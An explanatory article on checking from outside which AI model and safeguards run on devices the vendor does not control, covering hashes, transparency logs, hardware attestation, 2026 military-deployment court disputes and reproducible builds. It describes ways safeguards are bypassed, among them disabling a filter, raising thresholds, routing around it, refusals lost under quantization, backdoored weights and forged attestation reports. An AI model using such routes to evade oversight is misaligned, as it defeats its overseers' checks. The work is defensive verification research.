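# Verifying which AI model and safeguards run on devices the vendor does not control

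## What has to be checked, and the tools for checking it

Anyone who has an AI model's files and a suitable machine can run it. Many models run in data centres where the company that made them can see which version answers a request and quickly replace it. Others run on phones, sensors, a customer's own servers or closed military networks, where the maker usually sees nothing after delivery. Other people may still need to know what such a machine runs, for example a regulator that approved a particular version or a government that signed an agreement about it. Verification here means confirming from outside that the machine runs the model and safeguards its maker named.

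Suppose a company sells hospitals an assistant that answers staff questions about drugs and procedures. It runs without an internet connection on a box in the hospital's server room, and the brochure describes it as "model M behind filter F". M is a language model whose *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, are stored as files on the box's disk. F is part of the *safety wrapper*, the software around the model that filters or limits its inputs and outputs. The company is the *vendor*, which made the system and states what it runs. The hospital is the *holder*, which has physical possession of the box. A health ministry inspector who has to decide whether to believe the brochure is a *third party*, neither vendor nor holder.

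Either the vendor or the holder could make the claim false. The vendor might have shipped a smaller, cheaper model than the one it submitted for approval. The hospital might have switched F off because it kept refusing pharmacists' legitimate questions about lethal doses. A technician can also cause the same mismatch accidentally by restoring an old backup.

### Four questions

The inspector wants to know whether the device runs model M behind safeguard F. This involves four questions, and evidence that settles one can leave the others unresolved.

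1. Which files did the vendor claim? "Model M" is a name, and the inspector needs something she can compare with the contents of a disk.
2. Did this device load them? The right files may sit on the vendor's website, or even on the box's own disk, while the box runs something else.
3. Did this particular answer pass through them? A box that loaded M and F this morning may still have another route to the model that skips the filter.
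4. Is the safeguard any good? F may be present, unaltered and in use, and still let through most of what it ought to stop.

A device can load the right files without using them to produce a given answer. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) point out in *VECODI*, a design for small devices, that the usual check on what a device has installed does not guarantee what the device computes afterwards. Linking an answer to a particular run requires *proof of execution*, which is evidence that a given program ran to completion and produced a given output.

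A model's quality is a separate question from whether it is the official release. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, treats model integrity, correct execution and robustness to hostile inputs as independent goals. It notes that an officially released model can still contain a backdoor.

### What "model M behind filter F" has to include

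For the brochure's claim to mean anything, the vendor has to identify at least seven things.

| Part | What it is | How the name could stay the same while the behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | The vendor retrains the model and keeps the name |
| Numerical precision | The number format and compression method of the stored weights | A compressed copy refuses less often |
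| Tokenizer | The component that cuts text into the units the model reads, with the template that marks who is speaking | An older template changes what reaches the model |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede the user's text | Someone deletes the line that rules out a topic |
| Filter model | A further model that classifies requests or answers | A smaller filter takes its place |
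| Thresholds | The scores at which the filter blocks | Someone raises the blocking score from 0.5 to 0.99 |
| Runtime | The software that executes the model and connects it to the filter | An update sends answers around the filter |

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), a paper on catching hosting companies that swap one model for another, defines a model's identity more broadly, as its family plus its size, and treats numerical precision as a variant within that identity. This definition is enough to expose a provider that claims to serve a three-billion-parameter Llama but serves a smaller Qwen. It is too coarse for a claim about safety, and the clearest evidence of this concerns precision.

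Precision is roughly the number of bits that store each weight. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model's files to about a quarter of their size, which gives vendors a reason to do it for small devices. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 lower-precision versions of six models with their baselines on text quality and how often they refused harmful requests. In nine of the 45, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved. In the worst case, a version of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 refused 68 points less often than its baseline and scored 8.5 points higher on quality, yet the family-and-size definition counts the two as the same model.

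Even "the 4-bit version" is too vague a description. Seven of the 11 versions that used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods, were among the nine bad cases, while none of the six that used Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, were. Kadadekar's largest models had about seven billion parameters and other language models did the judging, so the exact figures may not carry over to bigger systems. Two other papers found similar effects, though. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models at 3-bit precision and found new stereotyped answers on 6 to 21% of the test items that had shown no bias at full precision, a change that standard quality metrics did not detect. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) found that compression weakens the built-in refusals of models for small devices.

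The chat template, system prompt and runtime matter as well as the weights. *DiFR* (2025) compared the output of several companies that all serve Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy. Two of the companies used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains a good part of their divergence, although the study did not isolate this cause. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) places deployment configuration "inside the safety envelope" and examines whether batching, which means processing several requests together, can disrupt a model's refusals.

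Thresholds are perhaps the easiest part to forget, because each is a single number in a settings file. Changing that number can make F block almost nothing, even though every large file on the device stays exactly as the vendor shipped it.

### Hashes, signatures and logs

A *hash* turns a file of any size, including a file of weights, into a short fingerprint, and changing any bit of the file changes the fingerprint. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the word "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. The vendor can publish a hash for each of the seven parts, and the hash of an approved file then serves as its *reference value*. Hashes also resolve the ambiguity of "the 4-bit version", since AWQ and GPTQ copies are different files with different hashes. However, a hash shows only that two files differ, not whether the difference is a stray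 comment or a missing safeguard.

Anyone can publish a list of hashes, so the inspector also needs to confirm that her list came from the vendor. A *digital signature* lets her do this. The vendor signs the list with a secret key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Even if the inspector gets the list from the hospital's IT department, she can confirm that it was signed with the vendor's key and hasn't been altered since.

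The tools described so far don't stop the vendor from signing one list for the ministry and another for its customers. A *transparency log* is a public list that people can add entries to, but nobody can change or remove an entry unnoticed. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical specifications, describes how such logs can be used in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. An issuer signs a statement about a file and registers it with the log, which returns a signed receipt. Microsoft runs a signing service that works this way. If a statement is too large or sensitive to send, the issuer can register a hash of it instead, so a vendor can log its weights without revealing them. The web already has a log of this kind, Certificate Transparency, for the certificates that identify websites.

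Logging holds a dishonest issuer accountable, as the IETF document puts it, because other people can inspect the log, but it does not prevent dishonesty. It also depends on everyone seeing the same log. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a log's operator can cheat. The operator can show different histories to different readers (a split view) or replay an old history that was once valid (a rollback). To catch either, readers have to compare what they see or rely on independent witnesses, unless the log itself runs inside protected hardware.

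A program's hash identifies the program but does not show which source code it was built from. A *reproducible build* lets others check that link. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies. An inspector who has the source can then compute the reference hash herself.

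### Trusted hardware and measurements

All of this concerns files as the vendor published them. A hash reported by the box's own software can't prove which model the box loaded, because whoever replaced the model could also have replaced the program that reports the hash. The inspector needs a source of evidence that the box's ordinary software cannot alter.

Chip makers offer one in the *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can report what it loaded. The hash of the loaded software that the hardware records is the *measurement*. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer on AMD's version for servers, explain how the chip builds it up. A small separate processor on the chip takes the starting memory of the protected system one page at a time, and for each page computes

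new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions).

Each step includes the result of the previous one, so changing a single byte of any page, or the order in which the pages are loaded, changes the final measurement.

AMD's measurement covers the firmware, operating-system kernel, initial files and settings used to start the machine. It doesn't cover anything the machine loads later from a disk or a network, which is how model weights are typically loaded because they are large. A machine could therefore return the expected measurement while running the wrong model.

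Shiina and colleagues close this gap in their system by placing the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and configuration inside the software that the hardware does measure. At start-up, a loader checks the separately downloaded files against those hashes, and the inference program loads the model only if they match. Editing the list of hashes would change the measurement. The graphics processor needs a separate check because, as Oesch and colleagues warn, measuring only the main processor provides no information about an attached accelerator. In Shiina's system, a verifier program that is also part of the measured software checks the graphics processor before the model starts.

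### One remote attestation, step by step

*Remote attestation* is a signed report of a machine's measurement, which a distant party checks against the reference value. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary. The IETF published it in 2023 as an informational document, not a standard. The *attester* is the machine that has to prove something about itself, the *verifier* appraises the evidence, and the *relying party* acts on the verdict.

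In the hospital, the box is the attester and the inspector is the relying party. Suppose that a testing laboratory acts as verifier, and that for the moment the box has a network connection. The vendor supplies the reference values, and the chip maker vouches for the hardware. The hospital has no role at all in the exchange, although it is the one party that can open the case. (RFC 9334 does mention machine-learning models among its uses, but there the vendor is the one who needs convincing: it releases a confidential model only to a device that has passed.)

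The exchange then runs as follows.

1. The laboratory sends the box a *nonce*, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The protected software on the box passes the nonce to the hardware and asks for a report. The hardware already holds the measurement from start-up.
3. The hardware puts measurement and nonce into one report and signs it with its *attestation key*, a secret key inside the chip. AMD's chips derive theirs from secrets fused into the silicon at manufacture and from the firmware version, so no two chips sign with the same key.
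4. The laboratory checks the signature through a chain of certificates that ends at the chip maker's root key, of which it keeps its own copy. It also consults the chip maker's revocation list, which names certificates that no longer deserve trust, and rejects firmware older than a set minimum.
5. The laboratory confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and compares the measurement with the reference value.
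6. The inspector receives the result and decides what to do about it.

Step 4 establishes only that genuine hardware produced the report, and many people own such hardware. The comparison in step 5 connects the report to M and F. Asad and colleagues call the measurement "an identity, not a behavioural assertion". Even a perfect match shows only which bytes the machine started with, and an attacker who broke in an hour later would leave the measurement unchanged.

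The signature is also reliable only while the key stays secret. Someone who holds the device and extracts the key can forge reports, as the TEE.fail attack showed. Birkholz and colleagues therefore note that a verifier may have reason to trust a device on the verifier's own premises but distrust the same device on someone else's.

### When the device is offline

The hospital's box has no connection. RFC 9334 describes two routes for the evidence. In the "passport" model, the attester gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the "background-check" model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier. Both models require either the attester or the relying party to reach the verifier, and the RFC lists an unreachable verifier as one way the process can fail.

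A passport may be out of date. If the laboratory checked the box in March and the inspector reads the result in August, the date shows that the result is five months old, but she can't tell what the box has loaded since. A newer date from the box itself would not help much, because many TEEs have no trustworthy clock and rely on one outside their protection, which the holder may be able to set. RFC 9334 describes an alternative to clocks in which a central service periodically sends a marker to all parties, but an offline box does not receive it.

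The inspector could instead bring the verifier with her. RFC 9334 allows verifier and relying party to share one machine, so a laptop and a cable are enough for a fresh nonce. This proves that the box signed the report after the laptop sent the nonce. It does not prove that the measurement is equally recent, since the box may have saved it at start-up. RFC 9334 gives the sum that a careful verifier should do:

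time since the verifier sent the nonce + age of the measurement when the box signed it < permitted limit.

Suppose the reply takes two seconds, the box started 40 days ago and the limit is one day. The report fails only if the box gives the 40-day figure accurately, because the verifier cannot observe when the box started.

The laptop may also be checking against outdated information. In the ordinary procedure that Asad and colleagues describe, the verifier fetches the chip's certificate and the current revocation list from AMD's servers. In a basement without a signal, the laptop has to use stored copies. If AMD revoked this chip's certificate last week and the laptop's list is a month old, the report still passes. The minimum firmware version and the reference values can also be out of date, so the laptop may approve a version of F that the vendor has since withdrawn as defective.

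According to the IETF document, anyone with the log's public key can check a receipt without contacting the log. The inspector can therefore confirm on the spot that the vendor registered this list of hashes. Under the same document, an issuer that learns of a change in a file's quality should register a new statement, but the inspector cannot tell from an old receipt whether a newer statement exists.

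## Military deployments in 2026: OpenAI's cloud-only terms and Anthropic's court filings

The hospital's box is hard to check because the vendor handed over the model and can no longer observe it. A vendor can avoid this by keeping the model only on servers it can observe. OpenAI chose this approach in February 2026, when it agreed to supply models for classified work at the US Department of War (the current name of the Department of Defense). Anthropic, whose Claude models the Department had used since 2024, had given its models to others to run. In its dispute with the Department, Anthropic told two federal courts that it could neither monitor nor change those models.

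### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set out its terms on 28 February in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), and on 2 March it added wording about surveillance that did not change the technical arrangement. The deployment is "cloud-only", and OpenAI runs its "safety stack", a term that means roughly the same as safety wrapper. The stack includes classifiers, which are filter models that OpenAI can update while the Department is using the system. OpenAI does not supply models without safety training or install models on *edge devices*, which are machines at the place of use, such as a drone or a vehicle. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", though OpenAI doesn't specify what they can see or stop.

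The arrangement is supposed to protect three red lines, or uses that OpenAI refuses to support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI says that staying in the cloud "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". It argues that other labs have relied mainly on usage policies, which are rules that the customer accepts in a contract. OpenAI has a point, since a vendor that never sees the requests can't tell whether the customer is following those rules.

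However, "independently" here means independently of the Department. OpenAI mentions no outside auditor, and nobody can use the contract extracts it published to check what the servers are running, so someone in the position of the health ministry's inspector would have to rely on OpenAI's word.

The arrangement largely answers the first three of the four questions for OpenAI. OpenAI knows which model files it approved and can observe what its safety stack is running. If every request has to pass through that stack, it also knows that a given answer did. OpenAI doesn't name the operator of the servers, so it is unclear how much it sees of the underlying machines. It is also unclear whether the filters catch what they should, because the announcement contains no test results. The Department may not know when OpenAI changes a classifier, because the published terms don't promise it any notice.

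OpenAI also argues that a cloud deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on an edge device. That is plausible for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but a weapon with a working data link could in principle send its requests to a server. Keeping the model off edge devices therefore makes this use harder but does not rule it out, and any further restriction has to come from the contract and the classifiers. The contract bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, which is narrower than the red line. The classifiers check only what passes through them, so they can detect a request to rank the buildings in an aerial photograph but not what an officer later does with the ranking.

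Keeping models off edge devices is therefore an alternative to verifying them there, and its price is every use that needs a model without a connection. It also brings in a new claim, that no copy of the weights exists outside the cloud, which OpenAI is well placed to know and an outsider is not. (Modelwrap and the Weight Custody Manifest take another approach and release the weights only to approved software.)

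### What Anthropic told the courts

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* names two exceptions the company had requested to the Department of War's lawful use of Claude: mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department refused both, and in March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal status for suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate government systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in California and in Washington, and judges in both had to consider how much control a vendor keeps after delivery.

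The Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, so the models were not necessarily on a military base. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found it undisputed that Anthropic's role ended once it had provided the model to the Department or a main defence contractor. The holder could therefore be the Department, a contractor or a cloud company, but not Anthropic.

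In March an Anthropic witness named Ramasamy denied that the company maintained "any back door or remote 'kill switch'", in a court filing quoted in *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Anthropic gave more detail on 22 April in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. It argued that once a model is running inside a secure government system, the company cannot access it, alter it or shut it down, and that its staff cannot operate the classifiers and monitoring around it or see how the Department uses it.

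Claude Gov has one monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. According to the California court, Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the contract's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

In the brief, Anthropic claims somewhat less than the phrase "no kill switch" suggests. It wrote that it cannot push "undisclosed or unsanctioned changes", which does not rule out changes that the Department knows about and approves. Anthropic's cleared engineers may work on a deployed model with the Department's permission and oversight. Anthropic also accepts that it can influence a model before deployment, as any company that trains one can.

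Under this arrangement, the Department and its contractors are better placed than Anthropic to answer the four questions. They have the disks, so they can compare the weights on them with the files Anthropic delivered, and they can check whether prompts pass through the monitor. Anthropic knows only what it delivered, and the name "Claude" isn't enough to identify even that. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts.

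Evidence about the quality of the safeguards comes from testing. Cloud providers and the Department evaluate every new Claude model before approving it. They give it realistic prompts and compare its answers with baselines and human answers. These tests can show whether the model performs its tasks, but not whether anyone complies with the ban on mass surveillance, because that ban has no technical part to test.

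### The government's case and the evidence for it

Government lawyers argued in March that Anthropic could disrupt military operations by cutting off Claude or pushing harmful updates, and that the Department did not have to tolerate that risk. Their reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also warned of "drift", in which the model degrades as Anthropic introduces new data, and of a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

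On 27 August, the Northern District of California court found that nothing in the government's record described, "even at a high level", a technical means by which Anthropic could disable Claude remotely. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it had no such means, and by then had backed away from the idea of backdoor access. The finding does not prove that no connection existed, but the Department and its contractors ran the systems and were better placed than anyone to find one.

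Anthropic says that a deployed model's weights are static, and that it can replace a model but cannot modify it bit by bit the way ordinary software is updated. The holder could also check for drift by comparing hashes of the files taken on delivery and later. No such comparison by either side appears in the court's account of the evidence.

The black-box concern is harder to dismiss and is largely separate from kill switches. Oesch and colleagues noted that an officially released model can still contain a backdoor. If a vendor trained hidden behaviour into the weights, nobody would need to log in to trigger it, and a tester who never tried the right prompt could miss it. However, the government did not explain in its record why its own testing would fail to catch hidden biases. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model, which would include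 OpenAI's.

Updates give a vendor another kind of influence. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while the case ran. It observed that the Department relied on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, with built-in safeguards against uses that Anthropic considers harmful, and told both sides to address whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Anthropic answered that the government evaluates each model before using it. The Department can presumably turn down a replacement, but it then has to keep the older model or find another supplier.

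Anthropic's brief shows that the government gave the appeals court a further declaration by Michael in addition to the original memorandum. The declaration listed ways Anthropic could affect its models before delivery and continue to do so afterwards, and it referred to cleared Anthropic engineers. Anthropic replied that such engineers would have access only on the Department's terms.

This evidence was testimony, though much of it was about technology. The California court cited a single exhibit from Anthropic for its findings on Anthropic's access, and that part of the order mentions no access log, hash or attestation report from a deployed machine. Unrebutted testimony can be enough to decide a lawsuit between two parties, but an outside inspector would want more, since both parties might be mistaken or might share an interest in keeping quiet.

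The comparison with OpenAI is a problem for the government's argument about interference. OpenAI runs the safety stack and can change its classifiers during the deployment, so on the published terms it has more power to affect a live system than Anthropic described having. The access that lets a vendor check on its customer also lets it intervene. The Department could reply that it trusts OpenAI with that power, and trust was the only factor specific to Anthropic that the government still relied on in California. But measurements of a machine can't settle whether the Department should trust the company.

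### The appeals ruling

On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the Department had "ample support" for concluding that the continued integration of Claude into its systems presented a security risk covered by the statute, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority reasoned that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology.

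Supporting a conclusion about risk requires less evidence than proving that Anthropic could reach a running model. The statute covers the risk that an adversary will "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, and a vendor could do that before delivery. The judges' view of their own role also mattered. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Katsas and Rao questioned at the May hearing whether the court could second-guess the Secretary at all. The California court had ruled for Anthropic a month before the appeals decision, but on a separate designation under a different law.

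Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either before the same panel or the full court. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case. At that time, the petition was still pending and the September ruling stood.

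The Department has meanwhile been replacing Claude. Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other vendors' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). His figure is a claim about which models run on machines that Anthropic cannot see, and outsiders have only the Department's word for it.

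## Debian, Tor Browser and Signal: rebuilding software to check it

Some makers of ordinary software back their claims with evidence that outsiders can check. They publish the *source code*, the text that programmers write, and make their builds reproducible, so that anyone can recreate the distributed program from that code.

Few users rebuild software to check it. A *compiler* translates source code into *binaries*, the machine instructions that a processor runs. Most people download the binaries already built. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about the Linux distribution Debian, Levsen (2026) pointed out that nobody really knows how the source and the binaries correspond, not even the people who build them. An intruder on the build machine could add a backdoor to a binary, and someone who read every line of the source would not find it.

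### How two builds come out the same

Two people who compile the same source usually get slightly different files, even when nobody has tampered with anything. One cause is that they use different versions of the compiler or libraries, so Debian's build machines record what they used in a *.buildinfo* file for each package. Names and version numbers can still be ambiguous. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported that an engineer at Siemens had found Debian source packages listed several times under the same name and version, each with a different checksum.

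Anything the build downloads while it runs is also an input. In May 2026, a user's rebuild of grep, a text-search tool, did not match the published package, although the Linux distribution Arch listed it as reproducible. The build fetches translations from a remote server (Reproducible Builds, 2026), so its result can depend on when someone runs it.

Even with fixed inputs, a build's output depends on the machine and the time it runs. Levsen's slide on common causes gives the most emphasis to timestamps, then lists build paths and "all the rest". The Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part Two* (2013) describes many of the others. Some scripts listed files in whatever order the disk returned them, so the developers sorted the lists. Sorting depends on the computer's language settings, so they fixed those too, along with the time zone. They also removed the build machine's name from the program.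 Three bytes of the Windows version still changed at random, and the developers couldn't find the cause, so they overwrote them.

Building the same source code on different days can produce different files. Suppose a build writes a file containing only the day of the month, so that the program can display it. A person who builds on 1 May gets a file containing "1", and another who builds the same source on 2 May gets a file containing "2".

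| | Built on 1 May | Built on 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| File contents, if the build reads the computer's clock | 1 | 2 |
| SHA-256 hash begins | 6b86b273 | d4735e3a |
| File contents, if the build uses a fixed release date of 1 May | 1 | 1 |
| SHA-256 hash begins | 6b86b273 | 6b86b273 |

If a build writes the current time into a file, the hash of any package containing that file changes with each build. Using a fixed date removes this difference. Tor Browser's build settings for version 15.0.12 set the release date to 16:00 on 6 May 2026, regardless of when the build takes place (Tor Project, 2026).

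Independent *rebuilders* compile the source on their own machines and compare their hashes with the hash of the published binary. Once a build is reproducible, a mismatch is worth investigating. An intruder who controls the official build machine would have to alter every rebuilder's result in the same way to stay hidden.

### Debian's share and its new rule

Debian has two ways of counting how many of its packages are reproducible. The older one is a stress test that builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. In a June 2026 count for forky, the next Debian release, Reproducible Builds found that 36,485 packages (95.4%) came out identical on amd64, the usual type of PC processor, and 1,256 (3.3%) differed. Most of the rest failed to build.

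The stress test finds fragile packages, but it compares two test builds with each other, so it would miss a backdoor added on Debian's official machines. The newer service, reproduce.debian.net, takes each binary that Debian actually distributes, recreates the original build environment from the .buildinfo file and compares the results bit by bit. Levsen gave these figures in May 2026:

| Part of Debian | Share reproduced | Source packages with a mismatch |
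|---|---|---|
| forky, packages for any processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| forky, amd64 | 97.2% | 512 |
| forky, arm64 | 97.7% | 408 |
| trixie (current release), amd64 | 95.6% | 803 |
| trixie security updates, amd64 | 82.7% | 15 |

The security updates are a small group, so a few failures change the percentage a lot. They are also the packages users are under most pressure to install quickly.

Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* on 10 May that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". The day before, Debian's software had started blocking new packages from forky if nobody could reproduce them, and existing packages if they had stopped being reproducible. The previous rule, from 2017, was that packages *should* be reproducible. But Gevers added in a follow-up that maintainers could apply for exceptions to the new rule, and Levsen noted that packages that had never been reproducible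 could stay for now. Levsen regards reaching 100% reproducibility as "a political decision and nothing technical".

A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, and nearly all of the 512 mismatches on amd64 probably have harmless causes, such as stray timestamps. But a backdoor among them would look like another harmless mismatch, which is a good reason to reduce the number.

Debian users can run a tool that looks up whether the packages installed on their computer are reproducible. In an example from Levsen, who presented the Debian service, 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not. The result is only as reliable as the rebuilder that supplies it, and Levsen asked his audience whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him. He counted five or six rebuilders for Debian and asked for more. A transparency log where rebuilders could compare results was still future work.

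### Tor Browser's builders

Tor Browser is a version of Firefox that hides where its user is connecting from, which makes it an attractive target for governments. The Tor Project did not want one build machine or one signing key to be enough to compromise every user, so it made the browser's builds reproducible. The first reproducible version took one developer more than two months, according to the project's *Deterministic Builds Part One*.

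*The Design and Implementation of Tor Browser* (Perry, Clark and colleagues, 2024) describes how official builders check a release. Each builder compiles the whole release and produces a sorted list of every package's SHA-256 hash. Changing one byte in any package changes the list, so the builders only have to compare that file. The Tor Project publishes the list with a signature from each official builder whose build matched. The release checklist in Tor Project's *Update release prep templates* includes a step for staff to make sure that the builds match before signing begins.

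The checklist for Mullvad Browser, a sister product that the Tor Project makes with the VPN company Mullvad, calls for builds on at least two of three kinds of machine: one at the Tor Project, one at Mullvad and a developer's own (Tor Project, *Updated gitlab alpha build prep templates*). Vigier (2025) updated the checklist last November and kept the requirement that the builds match. This guards well against a break-in at one of the two organisations, but it is not an outside check, because all of these machines belong to people who make the browser.

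Outsiders can repeat the build because the source and scripts are public, but it isn't clear that many do. In the Tor Project's *Document how to verify reproducibility of build of a mullvad/tor browser release*, one of the developers suspects that many users don't know that the builds are reproducible or how to check them.

The Tor Project signs the Windows installer for Tor Browser with a key held in a hardware token, and the signature becomes part of the file. Nobody without the key can recreate those bytes, so a checker has to strip the signature off before comparing the installer with their own build.

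### Signal's check of the installed app

Signal, the encrypted messenger, has a procedure for checking its Android app that starts from the user's own phone. moxie0 (2016) announced the first version in *Reproducible Signal builds for Android* and called it a weekend hack. That version did not cover the ready-made libraries that handled voice calls.

Signal's *Update reproducible build script to handle acceptable resource differences* contains the current instructions. The user connects the phone to a computer and copies over the installed app, which consists of several files, including one for the phone's type of processor and one for its screen. The user then builds the same version from source in a standard environment that Signal supplies, and a script compares each built file with the matching file from the phone.

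The script cannot require identical files, because Google Play changes the app before it reaches the phone. Debian offers one correct file per processor type, so it is easy to agree on the file's hash. Google Play instead assembles a combination of components for each device, and a contributor to Reproducible Builds' *can device-specific binaries ever be considered meaningfully reproducible?* noted that Google Play may also add its own.

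In October 2025 these changes broke Signal's check. The Play Store had started adding attributes to some of the app's resource files, and the developer Greyson Parrelli wrote that Signal could not just leave whole files out of the comparison. He warned that a finer comparison would complicate a "currently-very-readable comparison script". Signal still made the change, in an update that added 1,736 lines across eight files and removed a sentence from the instructions describing the script as "short and easy to examine".

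This weakens the check, because a harmful change might pass as any difference the script tolerates, and the user now has more code to read before trusting a "match". The problem isn't new. In *Android bundles based on ESR 68 are not built reproducibly anymore*, the Tor developer boklm (2019) observed that Signal's script ignored a resource file that differed and that the cause remained unfixed.

Signal's record is also less consistent than Debian's or Tor's. A poster in the forum thread *Reproducible build of Signal* complained that the app had been reproducible for years in theory but not in practice, and that it contained closed libraries from Google. Signal says it now tests the reproducible build process automatically every day, but that bugs are still possible.

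F-Droid, an app store for free software, can rebuild an app from source and publish the developer's own signed copy only if the two match, as F-Droid's *Reproducible Builds* explains. The store then has no reason to alter the file. Apps from Apple's App Store are harder to check because Apple encrypts them, so an outsider needs a decrypted copy before comparing.

### Malicious source and compromised compilers

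A rebuild reproduces whatever is in the source, including a backdoor. The best-known recent example is the backdoor in xz, a compression tool in most Linux distributions. Over three years, someone using the name Jia Tan became a trusted maintainer of the project and inserted a backdoor that let an attacker run code on affected machines through the remote-login program ssh. Andres Freund, a database developer, discovered it in March 2024, perhaps with some luck, after noticing that logins were using too much processor time (Malka, 2025, *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*). He wrote that he first suspected Debian's package, then found that the backdoor came from the xz project itself (Openwall, 2024). An honest rebuilder who started from the official release would have produced the same backdoored library, with a matching hash.

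Part of the backdoor was only in the *tarballs*, the archives that a project releases for others to build from, not in the version-controlled source that reviewers normally read. A library built from the reviewed source should therefore have differed from one built from the tarball, and comparing the two might have exposed the backdoor. Malka argues that reproducible builds could have helped detect the attack. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) looks for ways to check the archives against the version-controlled source. Both methods work only if the attacker kept something out of the reviewed source. If the whole backdoor had been in that source and no reviewer had recognised it, every hash would have matched.

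Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* described a way to hide a backdoor from anyone reading the source code. Suppose someone tampers with a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program, and adds the same tampering whenever it compiles its own source. The backdoor then survives every rebuild, even if the source of both programs is clean. If all the rebuilders use descendants of that compiler, they all get the same backdoored binary.

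David A. Wheeler's reply, *diverse double-compiling*, uses an unrelated compiler, B, to check the suspect compiler, A, whose published source is S.

1. Compile S with B, which gives a new compiler, X.
2. Compile S with X, which gives another compiler, Y.
3. Compare Y with A.

Suppose A is a compiler binary, S is its source code, and X is the result of compiling S with a second compiler, B. X will not match A, because B produces different machine code from the same source, but X should behave as S prescribes. When X compiles S, the output, Y, should therefore be the same bytes that an untampered A produces from S. If Y and A are identical, A contains nothing that S does not account for, unless B has been tampered with in the same way. The test works only if compiling is deterministic, so it needs reproducible builds. In 2013 the Tor Project listed the test as future work, to be run across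 several Linux distributions.

*Bootstrappable builds* avoid the inherited compiler. They start with a program small enough for a person to inspect, use it to build a slightly more capable compiler, and repeat the process until they reach a modern one. The process can be awkward because, as a developer of one such project, GNU Mes, pointed out in 2025, it still goes through "ancient softwares" such as version 2.95.3 of the GCC compiler. Anyone using this method also still has to trust the processor.

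Firmware, the software built into hardware components, often comes without source code. Debian's rebuild service includes firmware packages, but for many of them the "source" is the manufacturer's finished binary. Rebuilding such a package just copies that binary into a new archive, so the hashes match without revealing anything about what the firmware does.

### Why code can be rebuilt and weights cannot

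Model weights are much like that firmware. Of the seven parts that the hospital's vendor has to identify, the runtime and the code connecting it to the filter are ordinary software, which outsiders can rebuild if the vendor publishes the source. The system prompt and the thresholds are short texts that an inspector can read. The weights of M, and of any filter model in F, are finished files that she can only hash.

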